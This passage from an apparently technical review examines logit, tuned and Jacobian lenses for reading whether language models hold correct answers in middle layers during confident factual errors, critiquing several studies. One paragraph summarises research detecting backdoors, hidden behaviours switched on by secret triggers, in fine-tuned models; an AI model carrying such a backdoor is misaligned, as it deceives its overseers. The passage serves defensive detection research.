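Regina is much larger than Yorkton and appears in far more text, so a model might rank it higher on any question about Saskatchewan. Saskatoon is the only other city in the province of comparable size, but it is the error under study, so it can't serve as the comparison. Similarly famous cities in other provinces would fit the question less well. Many other facts also lack an ideal comparison answer.

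Researchers can control for this by also asking a question to which Regina is a wrong answer, such as the largest city in Saskatchewan. Suppose Regina leads Yorkton by 4.0 points at layer 24 on the capital question. If it leads by 3.8 points on the largest-city question, almost all of the original lead reflects Regina's fame. If it leads by only 1.0, about 3 points are specific to the capital question. Subtracting the second lead from the first also removes any constant bias of the lens toward the token "Regina".

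Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, show how much such controls can matter. They searched for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They compared each altered model with the original, turned the differences into ranked lists of tokens, and checked how high a word related to the backdoor appeared. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false, because the control models produced similar results. The tokens reflected the training text rather than the backdoor.

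### Tokens that the lens favours

Even a careful comparison depends on the lens reading the middle layers accurately, and Belrose and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They averaged each token's probability over many positions in ordinary text, both under the lens and at the model's output. The two averages would match if the lens were unbiased, but in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, they differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This means, roughly, that the lens gave the tokens the model produces 16 to 32 times too little probability. For comparison, the outputs of two models from the Pythia family, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

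The lens works too badly on some models for its readings to be useful. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the last token the model had read. A rank of 50,000 for the correct answer in such a model would not be evidence of what the model knows.

The middle layers may store information in different directions from those the output matrix expects. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistical structure of the vectors differs more between layers that are further apart, and that a few dimensions with extreme values can distort the result. *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, a page on the website Oliver's Notes, attributes the failure to mismatched coordinates rather than missing information. The mismatch can also produce a false reversal. If a layer stores Saskatoon in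 a direction that the output matrix associates with Regina, the lens will show Regina ahead in the middle and Saskatoon ahead at the end, although no layer favoured Regina.

### Several wordings and many layers

A correct answer can usually start in several ways. A model asked for the capital of Saskatchewan might answer "Regina", "The capital is Regina" or "It's Regina". Most models also have different tokens for a word with and without a space before it. If a model usually answers in full sentences, "Regina" may rank low at the first position only because of style. Tracking the rank of "The" instead doesn't help, because the wrong answer "The capital is Saskatoon" also starts with "The".

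The probability of a correct answer is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, so scoring a single wording gives only a lower bound. For short facts, researchers can add "The capital of Saskatchewan is" to the prompt and read the prediction for the next position, where almost every answer will be a city name. Because this changes the prompt, they should check that the model still makes the same error.

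Checking every layer gives the correct answer many chances to rank first by luck. Suppose that Regina beats nine equally plausible rivals by luck at 10% of layers. If the 36 layers were independent, the chance of it ranking first at one or more of them would be 1 − 0.9³⁶, or about 98%. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above 10%. A study that reports the best gold rank at any layer will therefore seem to find knowledge that the model doesn't have. To correct for this, researchers can choose the layer on one set of questions and test it on another, or compare the correct answer's rank at its best layer with the rank of each matched false answer at its own best layer.

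Davide and Collovà's definition of suppression has this problem. They count a true answer as suppressed if the model states the falsehood while the true token appears among the top k tokens anywhere in a band of middle layers. The true token doesn't have to rank above the false one, or above other plausible answers, at any layer. The definition would therefore count a correct answer that ranked below the false one at every layer, and could count model B as well. Their figures for suppressed answers are better understood as counts of true answers that appeared in the top k somewhere in the middle layers.

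### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct the mismatch between layers. For each layer, it first multiplies the vector by a matrix A_ℓ and adds a constant vector b_ℓ, and then applies the ordinary logit lens:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ on ordinary text until the reading at layer ℓ is as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. It doesn't use the gold answers, so the lens can't memorise them. The lens predicts the model's output much better than the logit lens does, has much less bias towards particular tokens, and also works on BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

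A tuned lens trained on a base model also works fairly well on a post-trained version. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA-13B and applied it to Vicuna-13B, an assistant built from LLaMA-13B. On assistant conversations, it performed about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna directly. Researchers can therefore use the same lens before and after post-training, so a difference between the two readings is less likely to come from the lens.

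But training the tuned lens to predict the model's final output is a problem for anyone looking for suppressed answers, because in a confident error that output is the wrong answer. In the Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that the tuned lens tends to skip to the output. On a question about the colour of a planet, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer red. The logit lens showed Mars and then red in the later layers. The tuned lens showed red from 38% of the way through the model onwards, with Mars only at lower ranks.

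Oliver's Notes seems to go too far in arguing that such a simple correction cannot invent a prediction that the layer doesn't contain. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in roughly the first third of the model, almost all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. In those layers, the tuned lens mostly shows tokens that are likely in general. Belrose and colleagues still used it to find better predictions in earlier layers when the prompt contained wrong examples, so it can reveal answers that the model doesn't give. But if the tuned lens never shows Regina ahead, that is weaker evidence against suppression than the same result from a lens with a different target.

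### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens to measure what a middle layer's vector does to later output. Suppose someone slightly changes the vector h_ℓ at position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors at position t and at later positions t′. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t is the matrix that describes how each number in the final vector responds to a small change in each number in the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over a thousand text samples:

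J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], over t, t′ ≥ t and texts

They then use this matrix in place of all the later layers:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

A toy model with vectors of two numbers shows the difference. Let Saskatoon's row of the output matrix be (1, 0) and Regina's (0, 1), and ignore the normalisation. If the vector at layer 16 is (1, 3), the logit lens gives Saskatoon a score of 1 and Regina a score of 3. But suppose that the later layers normally swap the two numbers. Then

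J = [0 1; 1 0] and J h = (3, 1)

so the Jacobian lens gives Saskatoon 3 and Regina 1. In this case the logit lens would have suggested a suppressed answer that was never there.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that required the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to work out an unstated intermediate step, such as Mars in the question above. They counted how often the known step appeared among each lens's top tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, beating the logit lens by a little on two and by a lot on four. The tuned lens did worst. The three lenses agreed in the last few layers, and their output was mostly noise in the first third.

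This is good evidence that the Jacobian lens finds intermediate steps, but not necessarily that it finds displaced answers. Mars is a step on the way to red, whereas Regina and Saskatoon are alternative answers to the same question. The Jacobian also covers everything the model might say later, not only the next token. A high score for Regina could mean the model is likely to mention Regina in the following sentence, perhaps as another major city in the province. Matched false answers are therefore as necessary here as with the logit lens.

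Because J_ℓ is an average, it describes what the later layers usually do, not what they did on this question. This can help if the later layers suppressed Regina only in response to this prompt, since the average would hardly reflect that suppression and the reading at a middle layer could still show Regina ahead. But the reading may also differ from the output because the average fits this question poorly.

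According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the reference code differs from the published formula in that it adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and skips the first 16 positions of each text. They also describe a refined version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the J++-lens, which combines eight averages, with weights chosen so that known intermediate steps appear in the readings. This reduces noise, but because the weights are fitted to questions with known answers, researchers need to test the lens on different questions.

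Names that span several tokens remain difficult to read. When the unspoken step was "photosynthesis", the Jacobian lens showed at best "phot". On 126 questions with intermediate steps of one to four tokens, its success rate fell sharply as the steps got longer, and averaging the scores of a word's fragments didn't help. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a template lens. They collected short passages that each led up to a particular word, and averaged the model's vectors just before the word would appear. This lens performed about equally well for words of any length. However, researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance, and it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate step, as the tuned lens does.

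### A low rank does not prove absence

No lens can show that a model lacks the correct answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. The model continued with "unacceptable", so it had evidently used the part of speech, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens readings. When they gave it the same passage but asked it to name the part of speech, related words did appear. So a model can use information that a lens doesn't show, and whether the lens shows it can depend on the question.

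Gurnee and colleagues also split the vectors for various concepts into a readable part, which the Jacobian lens can express with a few tokens, and a remainder. The readable part typically contained only 6–7% of the variance, but it had the most influence on the model's output. When they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and swapped in the readable part of another item, the new item reached the top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%. So if Regina ranks poorly under the Jacobian lens, it is probably not in a form that the model is ready to output, at least at that layer. The model could still hold the fact in another form, or produce it in response to a different question.

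A high rank also does not show that later layers use the information, even when Regina ranks above every matched false answer. To find out, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Reading without knowing the answer

Gold rank, gold log-probability and the margin can only be computed if the gold answer is already known, so none of them can recover it for a user who doesn't know the capital. Petrowitsch and colleagues likewise describe their own scores as a yardstick for comparing methods, not a detector, because a real auditor would not know the target word in advance.

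One could try to avoid this by always taking the top token at layer 24. That would give the right answer for model A in the worked example and Saskatoon for model B, but it would also change some answers that were already right. On the question about the planet's colour, the top token at a middle layer may be Mars, because the model has to identify the planet before it can answer red. When Sonnet 4.5 silently worked out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared in its readings before "seven". Taking the answer from those layers would replace red with Mars and seven with nine.

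Even a small rate of such damage can outweigh the benefits. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and makes confident errors on the other 100. If the rule fixes 30 of the errors, it must spoil fewer than 30 of the 900 correct answers, or 3.3%, to improve accuracy. A study that applies the lens only to known errors cannot measure this damage, because it excludes the answers that the rule might spoil.

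Some lens readings don't require the correct answer. *TriLens* (2026) computes the entropy of the lens's probabilities at every layer, separately for the running total and for the outputs of the layer's two main components. A detector can check these entropies for patterns that are more common in wrong answers, and researchers need the correct answers only to train and test it. Like the probes trained on a layer's vectors, the detector could flag Saskatoon as doubtful but could not identify Regina as the correct answer.

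## Layer-by-layer readings of errors on ordinary factual questions

The most detailed readings of real models' confident errors come from Huang and colleagues, who applied the logit lens to Mistral-7B (version 0.3, from 2024) and Qwen3-8B (from 2025). From each post-trained model, they took 500 confident errors that recurred when they resampled the question, and 500 confident correct answers. The base models made so few confident errors that the researchers used all of them, 97 from Mistral and 50 from Qwen, again alongside 500 correct answers.

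### How late the answer settles

For every question, they recorded the layer from which the first token of the model's eventual answer stayed top-ranked. The table gives the average as a percentage of the model's depth.

| Model | Confident errors | Confident correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 89.2% | 87.8% |
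| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 98.2% | 98.2% |

The wrong answers in these errors settle late, but correct answers settle almost as late. Late settling therefore seems to be normal for these models, at least under the logit lens. A wrong answer would also settle late if it displaced, near the end, a correct answer that led in the middle layers, but late settling alone is not a sign that this happened. Settling depth separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.50 in the post-trained Qwen3-8B, which is no better than guessing, and 0.61 in Mistral-7B.

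The top token's lead over the runner-up followed the same pattern. In Mistral-7B it stayed at about 0.3 points or less through layer 26 of 32, then grew to more than 4 points within three layers, whether the answer was right or wrong. Huang and colleagues' own probes reached an AUROC of about 0.73 at layer 8, so their conclusion that a confident error has no early sign inside the model is too strong. The vectors differ between right and wrong answers, although the leading token settles at about the same layer in both.

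In these readings, the token the model eventually output ranked first in fewer than a quarter of cases through the first 80% of the layers. A simple recovery rule that always took the top token from one of those layers would therefore change most of the answers that were already right.

### Gold ranks on confident errors

Huang and colleagues then checked the rank of the gold answer's first token in the same 500 errors from each post-trained model. They used the best rank among different spellings, such as the token with and without a leading space.

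| Model and dataset | Errors | Gold in top 2 | Gold in top 5 | Gold in top 100 | Median gold rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 180 | 24.4% | 46.1% | 91.7% | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 190 | 31.6% | 55.8% | 93.7% | 5 |
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 320 | 10.0% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 310 | 12.6% | 28.1% | 81.0% | 16 |

They treat TriviaQA as a set of common facts and PopQA as a set of obscure ones, and conclude that the correct answer is easy to recover from a model's layers for common facts and hard to recover for obscure ones. These labels are rough, because the questions about the capital of Saskatchewan and the director of *Star Wars* both come from PopQA. PopQA records how many views each subject's Wikipedia page gets, so splitting its errors by page views would have been a cleaner test of whether fame matters.

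Huang and colleagues don't state the layer at which they took these ranks, but it is almost certainly the last one. Across both datasets, the gold token ranked first on 3.8% of Mistral's errors, compared with 94.4% for confident correct answers, and no middle layer has a rate close to 94.4%. The ranks therefore describe the model's output and cannot show whether the correct answer ranked higher in the middle layers. Huang and colleagues would need to show that it did before calling it suppressed.

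They also didn't measure matched false answers. A median rank of 5 would mean much more if other plausible answers typically ranked 500th than if they ranked 6th. Some of the best ranks occur only because the correct and wrong answers start with the same token. This is presumably why the first token of the correct answer ranked first on 11.6% of Qwen's TriviaQA errors. For example, the model might answer "George Miller" when the correct answer is George Lucas.

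Ranks also make the correct answer look closer than it is. The first token of the stated answer led that of the correct answer by an average of 9.8 points in Mistral and 10.4 points in Qwen, making it about 18,000 and 34,000 times as probable. Even when the correct token ranked between second and fifth, the median gap was 4.5 to 5.3 points, or a factor of roughly 90 to 200. Many of the tokens in those places were not answers, since 27% of Mistral's were punctuation or short fragments and 39% of Qwen's were single characters. Someone who knew an answer was wrong and took the second-ranked token instead would get the correct first token for about 11% of Mistral's errors and 14% of Qwen's.

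### Eight cases with a reading from the middle

Although the probes cannot test this, Huang and colleagues cite them in their main text as evidence that the middle layers do not retain the correct token. Their appendix points the other way. There they credit the models with genuine memory of common facts, and list eight errors from Mistral-7B, Mistral-Nemo-12B (2024) and Qwen3-8B with the gold rank at two layers:

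| Question | Correct answer | Model's answer | Gold rank at layer 16 | Gold rank one layer before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of the Battle of Waterloo | Belgium | France | 2 | 18 |
| Nobel Prize in Literature, 1968 | Yasunari Kawabata | Yukio Mishima | 2 | 22 |
| Capital of Saskatchewan | Regina | Saskatoon | 2 | 14 |
| Director of *Star Wars* | George Lucas | Guillermo del Toro | 3 | 42 |
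| Discoverer of helium on Earth | William Ramsay | Joseph Norman Lockyer | 4 | 31 |
| Author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* | John le Carré | Ian Fleming | 5 | 64 |
| Sport of Juan Manuel Fangio | Car racing | Motorcycle racing | 8 | 53 |
| Founding year of the University of San Diego | 1949 | 1851 | 12 | 95 |

In the first six cases, the gold token ranked between 2nd and 5th at layer 16 and between 14th and 64th near the end. A token is unlikely to rank second out of 151,936 by chance, so the middle layers evidently contained something related to the answer. Huang and colleagues don't report the ranks of matched false answers, such as the Netherlands for Waterloo, so it is unclear whether that was the fact itself or only the topic. They also don't report the rank of the wrong answer the model gave. None of the eight gold tokens ranked first at layer 16, so France may already have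 ranked above Belgium there.

The falls in rank may also reflect only small changes in score, because the leading tokens tend to have similar scores at that depth. The second reading, in which Regina ranked 14th, was at layer 35. In the post-trained Qwen3-8B, the token the model eventually outputs takes the lead at layer 35.3 of 36 on average, so Saskatoon may not have ranked first yet either.

The cases also don't look typical. The Waterloo and helium questions come from TriviaQA, and their gold tokens ranked 18th and 31st near the end, whereas the median for TriviaQA errors was 5 or 6. Either the correct token tends to climb again in the last layer, or Huang and colleagues picked cases with unusually large falls. They don't explain how they chose the cases. Eight chosen cases can show that such falls happen, but not how often. The same two readings for all 500 errors, with a few matched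 false answers for each, would give a much better idea of the frequency and should be easy to obtain.

Their commentary doesn't always match the table, either. They write that the correct answers to the Fangio and San Diego questions stayed below rank 50 at every layer, but in the table those answers rank 8th and 12th at layer 16.

### What the wrong answers have in common

Huang and colleagues classified a sample of 100 confident errors from each of the five model families, and 90.6% were confusions rather than inventions. Some confusions named a close neighbour within the topic, such as Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré, and others named a contemporary, such as Mishima instead of Kawabata. Of the seven answers that the annotators did not confirm as false, three were a matter of precision, such as naming Woodstock instead of Blenheim Palace as Winston Churchill's birthplace, two were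 valid names missing from the answer list, and two were mistakes in extracting the answer.

The remaining 9.4%, which they attribute to missing knowledge, may also include confusions. For example, Mistral gave 1851 as the founding year of the University of San Diego, which is when Santa Clara University, another Catholic university in California, was founded.

Some of the apparent confusions may be guesses. In the ranking analysis, the gold token ranked below 100th on about 25% of Mistral's errors and 14% of Qwen's. A low rank doesn't prove that the model lacks the answer, but missing knowledge may be more common than the 9.4% figure suggests.

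### Facts never retrieved and facts not selected

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024), Yu, Cao and colleagues tried to make this distinction from inside the model. They used about 80,000 prompts, such as "The capital city of France is", that each have one correct entity as the continuation. They tested an instruction-trained Llama-2 (2023, 7 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B (2023) and GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters).

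Their method relies on the two components that every layer contains. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. According to earlier research they cite, a model retrieves a fact in two steps. First, the MLPs add information about the subject at the position of its last token. Attention in later layers then selects the piece that answers the question and carries it to the end of the prompt, where the answer will appear.

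Yu and colleagues applied the logit lens to each MLP's output at the subject's last token and recorded the correct answer's best rank across layers. If the answer never reached the top 1% of the vocabulary (rank 320 for Llama-2 and 502 for the others), they concluded that the model had not retrieved the fact, and otherwise that it had retrieved the fact but failed to select it.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors with the fact never retrieved | Errors with the fact retrieved but not selected |
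|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The vast majority of correctly answered prompts passed the 1% test, so the test probably captures something the models need to answer correctly. But it is lenient, because if the layers were independent, a random token would reach the top 1% in at least one of Llama-2's 32 layers about 27% of the time. The layers are not independent, which lowers that figure, but names related to the subject should pass much more often than random tokens.

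A bigger problem is that the correct answer can pass the test even if the model doesn't know the fact. In "The capital of Saskatchewan is", the subject's last token is the end of "Saskatchewan". Regina, Saskatoon and Moose Jaw could all be among the top 320 tokens there simply because they are cities in Saskatchewan. The second group could therefore include both errors where the model had learned which city is the capital and errors where it only had a list of candidates. Yu and colleagues don't report how often a wrong answer of the same type passes.

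Their other measurements support a real difference between the groups. They measured how closely the subject's input vector aligned with the vectors of the right and wrong answers. Where the model had supposedly retrieved the fact, both alignments were strong, but the one with the wrong answer was stronger (1.69 compared with 1.17). Where it had not, the alignment was 0.81 with the wrong answer and 0.47 with the right one. In the first group, the correct answer seems more likely to have been weaker than the wrong one throughout than to have been suppressed by a late layer.

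Yu and colleagues also added random noise to the subject's input vectors. In the never-retrieved group, 86% of the noise samples failed to make the model prefer the right answer over its wrong one, compared with only 45% in the other group. The lower rate may mean that the right answer was close behind the wrong one in that group, although noise can also weaken a wrong association without revealing any knowledge. They then swapped the outputs of single components between the original and noisy runs. Lower-layer MLPs had the most influence on errors in the never-retrieved group, while upper-layer attention had the most influence in the other group.

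It is unclear whether any of this applies to confident errors, because most of these errors were not confident. The average entropy of the next-token probabilities was 4.54 in the never-retrieved group and 4.76 in the other group. If the unit is nats, both averages are close to the entropy of an even choice among 100 tokens, whereas the entropy for Saskatoon was below 0.1. Yu and colleagues state that the models were less certain when they had not retrieved the fact, but these averages show the opposite.

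### Middle layers that favour the wrong answer

Later layers can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) found this in many of the 17 models it tested, which had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the 17 were Qwen2.5 models from 2024. The others included Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, also from 2024, and Qwen3-8B.

Deng used 278 pairs of short texts that differ in a single element, such as a "not", which reverses the correct answer. Take the invented pair "The valve is open" and "The valve is not open", each followed by the question of whether water can flow. Let m₁ be the score of "yes" minus the score of "no" after the first text, and m₂ the same difference after the second. The measure is

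D_ℓ = m₁ − m₂ at layer ℓ

and it should be positive. Suppose that m₁ is 1.0 and m₂ is 1.8 at a middle layer. Then D is −0.8, so the layer leans the wrong way, even though "yes" scores higher in both cases. At the output, m₁ might be 4 and m₂ −4, which gives a D of 8. The subtraction removes any general preference for "yes", including a constant bias of the lens, just as a second question about Regina would.

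The models ended up right on at least 97% of the pairs, but D often had the wrong sign somewhere between 25% and 90% of the way through the layers. Since this could be an error of the logit lens, Deng also transplanted the middle-layer vectors into a neutral prompt to see which answer they produced. In the larger Qwen2.5 models, the vectors pushed the model towards the wrong answer. In Llama-3-8B, the logit lens showed a dip of 0.72, but the transplant showed one of only 0.023. This thirtyfold discrepancy is a good reason to be careful with Huang and colleagues' readings, which rely on the logit lens and were not checked this way.

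To test whether the late layers correct the answer, Deng removed the contributions of the last 15% of layers. Accuracy on the pairs in Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 98% to 95%, so most answers didn't depend on a late correction. But the removal changed 11% of answers in the third of items with the deepest dips, and none in the third with the shallowest. On a second task, which asked who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%.

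The effect of post-training varied by model family. It deepened the dip in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more, but made it slightly shallower in Llama-3-8B and had no clear effect in Qwen3-8B. Deng also trained two models to reverse an answer they had preferred, and both learned to do so at the output. Judging by the logit lens, Qwen2.5-7B kept its old preference in the middle layers and reversed it late, whereas Llama-3-8B changed the preference earlier. The Qwen result is fairly close to what suppression would look like, and it shows that fine-tuning can change a model's output while leaving much of the older preference in the middle layers.

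The prompts in these tests contained the information needed to answer, so the tests don't show how a model recalls a fact such as the capital of Saskatchewan. They do show a problem with studying only errors. Deng's models almost always gave the right final answer, so when the middle layers disagreed with the output, the middle layers were usually wrong. Huang and colleagues examined eight cases in which the final answer was wrong, so a disagreement could make the middle layers look more reliable than the output. A user who doesn't know the answer can't tell from a disagreement which of the two is right.

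### Multiple-choice questions

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can check directly whether an earlier layer gives better answers than the output. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used the logit lens to rank the option letters A to D at every layer of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B (2024), Granite-3.3-2B (an IBM model from 2025) and Qwen3-4B (2025). They used 100 questions from each of four datasets.

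They looked for the layer where the average rank of the model's eventual choice improved most. This was layer 25 for Qwen on all four datasets, layer 18 for Llama on three of them (23 on the fourth) and layer 32 or 33 for Granite. The table shows accuracy just before that layer, at that layer and at the output.

| Dataset | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Granite-3.3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 26% → 87% → 86% | 24% → 63% → 80% | 30% → 56% → 72% |
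| QASC | 31% → 70% → 72% | 28% → 59% → 74% | 27% → 51% → 67% |
| MMLU-Pro | 23% → 58% → 61% | 25% → 45% → 59% | 32% → 45% → 47% |
| SuperGPQA | 24% → 40% → 41% | 29% → 41% → 32% | 27% → 36% → 41% |

Taking the answer from the decision layer is a usable recovery procedure because it doesn't require knowing which option is correct, but it would mostly have reduced accuracy. The model's output was more accurate in ten of these twelve comparisons, and in one the two differed by a single point. In the remaining comparison, Llama on the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA, accuracy fell by 9 points after the decision layer, though with only 100 questions this could well be chance. On each of the other datasets, using the decision layer would have lowered Llama's accuracy by 14 to 17 points.

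Even with these totals, the middle layers could have been right on some questions that the output got wrong, as long as the reverse was true of more questions. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also didn't analyse confident errors separately.

Before the decision layer, the model may already represent the right option's content without having linked it to a letter, so accuracy near 25% there doesn't show that the answer is absent. The choice of labels mattered, since the jump in accuracy was sharper with letters and Arabic numerals than with Roman numerals. The set of candidates also affects how late an answer seems to settle. Qwen3-4B chose among four letters about 69% of the way through its 36 layers, whereas the related Qwen3-8B settled on a first token from its whole vocabulary at 98%. Part of that difference may come from competition with tokens that are not answers.

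### Feeding the model a right or a wrong answer

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) uses teacher forcing to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. The 300 questions cover financial rules, medical protocols and transport, and each has one right and one wrong single-token answer. The paper tests LLaMA-2 13B (2023) and six smaller models from 2024: Mistral-7B, Gemma 2 2B, StableLM-2 1.6B, Qwen2 1.5B and two versions of Llama 3.2. Marín set aside the Qwen2 results because that model splits some answers into several tokens.

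Each model processed each question once with the right answer, once with the wrong answer and once with no answer. At every layer, Marín subtracted the vector for the question alone from the other two. The two resulting vectors had nearly the same average length but pointed in increasingly different directions. The cosine of the angle between them fell from 1.00 to between 0.65 and 0.80 in the middle layers, an angle of about 37 to 49 degrees. The starting value is odd because two different tokens should have different vectors from the outset, so the cosine should already be below 1.

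Marín then used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the right and wrong tokens:

κ_ℓ = p_ℓ(right) / (p_ℓ(right) + p_ℓ(wrong))

When the input contained the right answer, κ rose to between 0.72 and 0.93 at the output. When it contained the wrong answer, κ fell as low as 0.08 in LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 2B, so the wrong token was about 11.5 times as probable as the right one.

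Despite the title, this isn't good evidence that the models reject wrong answers. In both runs, the lens favours the token that the model has just read, and a model that simply kept a trace of its last input would produce the same pattern. Marín acknowledges this and suggests a third run with an unrelated token to tell the two explanations apart. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because 0.08 is the lowest value at any layer, while the values for the right answer come from the last layer.

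Marín also moved vectors from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one, one layer at a time. In the two models where this test worked properly, no group of neighbouring layers reliably restored the right answer.

The experiment shows that a model's vectors depend on whether it has read a right or a wrong answer, but it does not show which answer the model would have given. Showing that would require reading the vectors before the answer appears in the input. Of the controls Marín lists as still to be done, this is the one that would help show whether the middle layers favoured the right answer.

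### Popular myths

None of these five studies reports middle-layer readings on popular myths such as those in TruthfulQA. Yu and colleagues come closest, but they scored answers to TruthfulQA questions only at the output. They used teacher forcing to score the true and false answers, and counted a model as correct if a true answer had the highest average log-probability per token.

They then fine-tuned the models on the questions they had got wrong, and rewarded MLP and attention outputs that favoured the true answer. On paraphrases of those questions, Llama-2 reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Because the training supplied the true answers, the improvement doesn't show that the model already had them before fine-tuning.

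A layer-by-layer test on myths would need answers that start with the same words. "Nothing happens" and "You get seven years of bad luck" differ from the first word, so the lens would mainly compare "Nothing" with "You". A layer that generally favoured denials would then look truthful, because true answers to questions about myths often contain a negation. "You get broken glass" and "You get bad luck" would be a better pair because both start with "You get", and "You get free money" could serve as a matched false answer.

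## Readings when the prompt or task leads a model away from what it knows

Nobody has shown that Qwen3-8B knows the capital of Saskatchewan, so a low rank for Regina could equally mean that the model lacks the fact or that it suppresses it. Researchers can get around this by starting with a question that the model answers correctly, then changing the prompt or the task until it gives a false answer. If a model answers Regina when the question stands alone, but Saskatoon when the user mentions growing up "in the capital, Saskatoon", it clearly has the fact, and researchers can then investigate what happened to it. Simhi and colleagues chose their questions this way before adding distracting preambles.

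The drawback of this design is that the falsehood often comes from the prompt. The model may be copying the user, deferring to them or following an instruction, none of which requires a false association in its weights. The design also leaves out confident misconceptions, which the model states without such prompting.

### False worked examples

The hope of finding better answers in the middle layers comes largely from *Overthinking the Truth*, by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023). They gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, all with wrong labels, followed by a new item to classify. In their toy task, which sorts words into plants, sports and animals, a prompt might label "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as sports. If the new item is "beet", the correct label is still "plant/vegetable", but the examples suggest "sport".

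The eleven models had between 410 million and 20 billion parameters. They included GPT-J (6 billion), Llama-2 7B and four Pythia models, and three of the eleven had instruction training. Besides the toy task, the study used 14 real datasets, on topics such as sentiment, hate speech and whether one sentence follows from another. Halawi and colleagues adjusted the scoring because models tend to prefer certain labels regardless of the text. With two possible labels, an answer counted as correct if the right label's probability was above that label's median across the dataset.

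GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with 40 wrong examples in the prompt than with 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples suggested, so it was copying their pattern and not just making random errors.

Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer. Accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples up to a critical layer, around layer 13 or 14 in GPT-J, and then diverged. With wrong examples, the middle layers were more accurate than the output. The table compares the full model with one that skips the later layers, averaged over the 14 datasets.

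| Model | Last layer kept | Wrong examples: full model → stopped early | Correct examples: full model → stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 30 | 42.0% → 44.6% | 54.2% → 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 16 | 37.4% → 47.7% | 65.5% → 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 | 45.2% → 46.1% | 61.7% → 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain is clearly more than noise. The effect also appeared in Llama-2 7B, where the first 19 layers did better than the full model on all 14 datasets.

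Guessing would average roughly 37% on these datasets, so GPT-J's layer 16 was well above chance, while its output was close to chance. This suggests that the middle layers contain real information about the right label. A layer without that information could also beat the output if wrong examples pushed the output below chance, but it would not score well above chance itself. However, stopping early recovered only 10.3 of the 28.1 points that GPT-J lost to the wrong examples.

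Stopping early can also be used to recover correct answers, and it did little damage. Stopping GPT-J at layer 16 gained 10.3 points on prompts with wrong examples and lost 1.5 on prompts with correct ones, so always stopping there would improve results overall if more than about 13% of prompts had wrong examples. However, the layer may have been chosen based on these results, in which case the gain on new tasks would be somewhat smaller.

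These averages don't show what GPT-J knew about any particular text. It misclassified about a third of the texts even with correct examples, and Halawi and colleagues didn't check whether GPT-J could otherwise classify the texts that layer 16 got right. They also didn't measure GPT-J's confidence in its wrong answers.

The result also depends on the wording of the prompt. With the labels "A" and "B" instead of "Positive" and "Negative" for film reviews, the middle layers did no better than guessing. With the original labels, accuracy rose and then fell under only 10 of 15 prompt formats. This suggests that the middle layers reflect an ordinary association between the text and a word such as "positive", which the model forms before the labels in the examples take effect.

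### Attention heads that copy false labels

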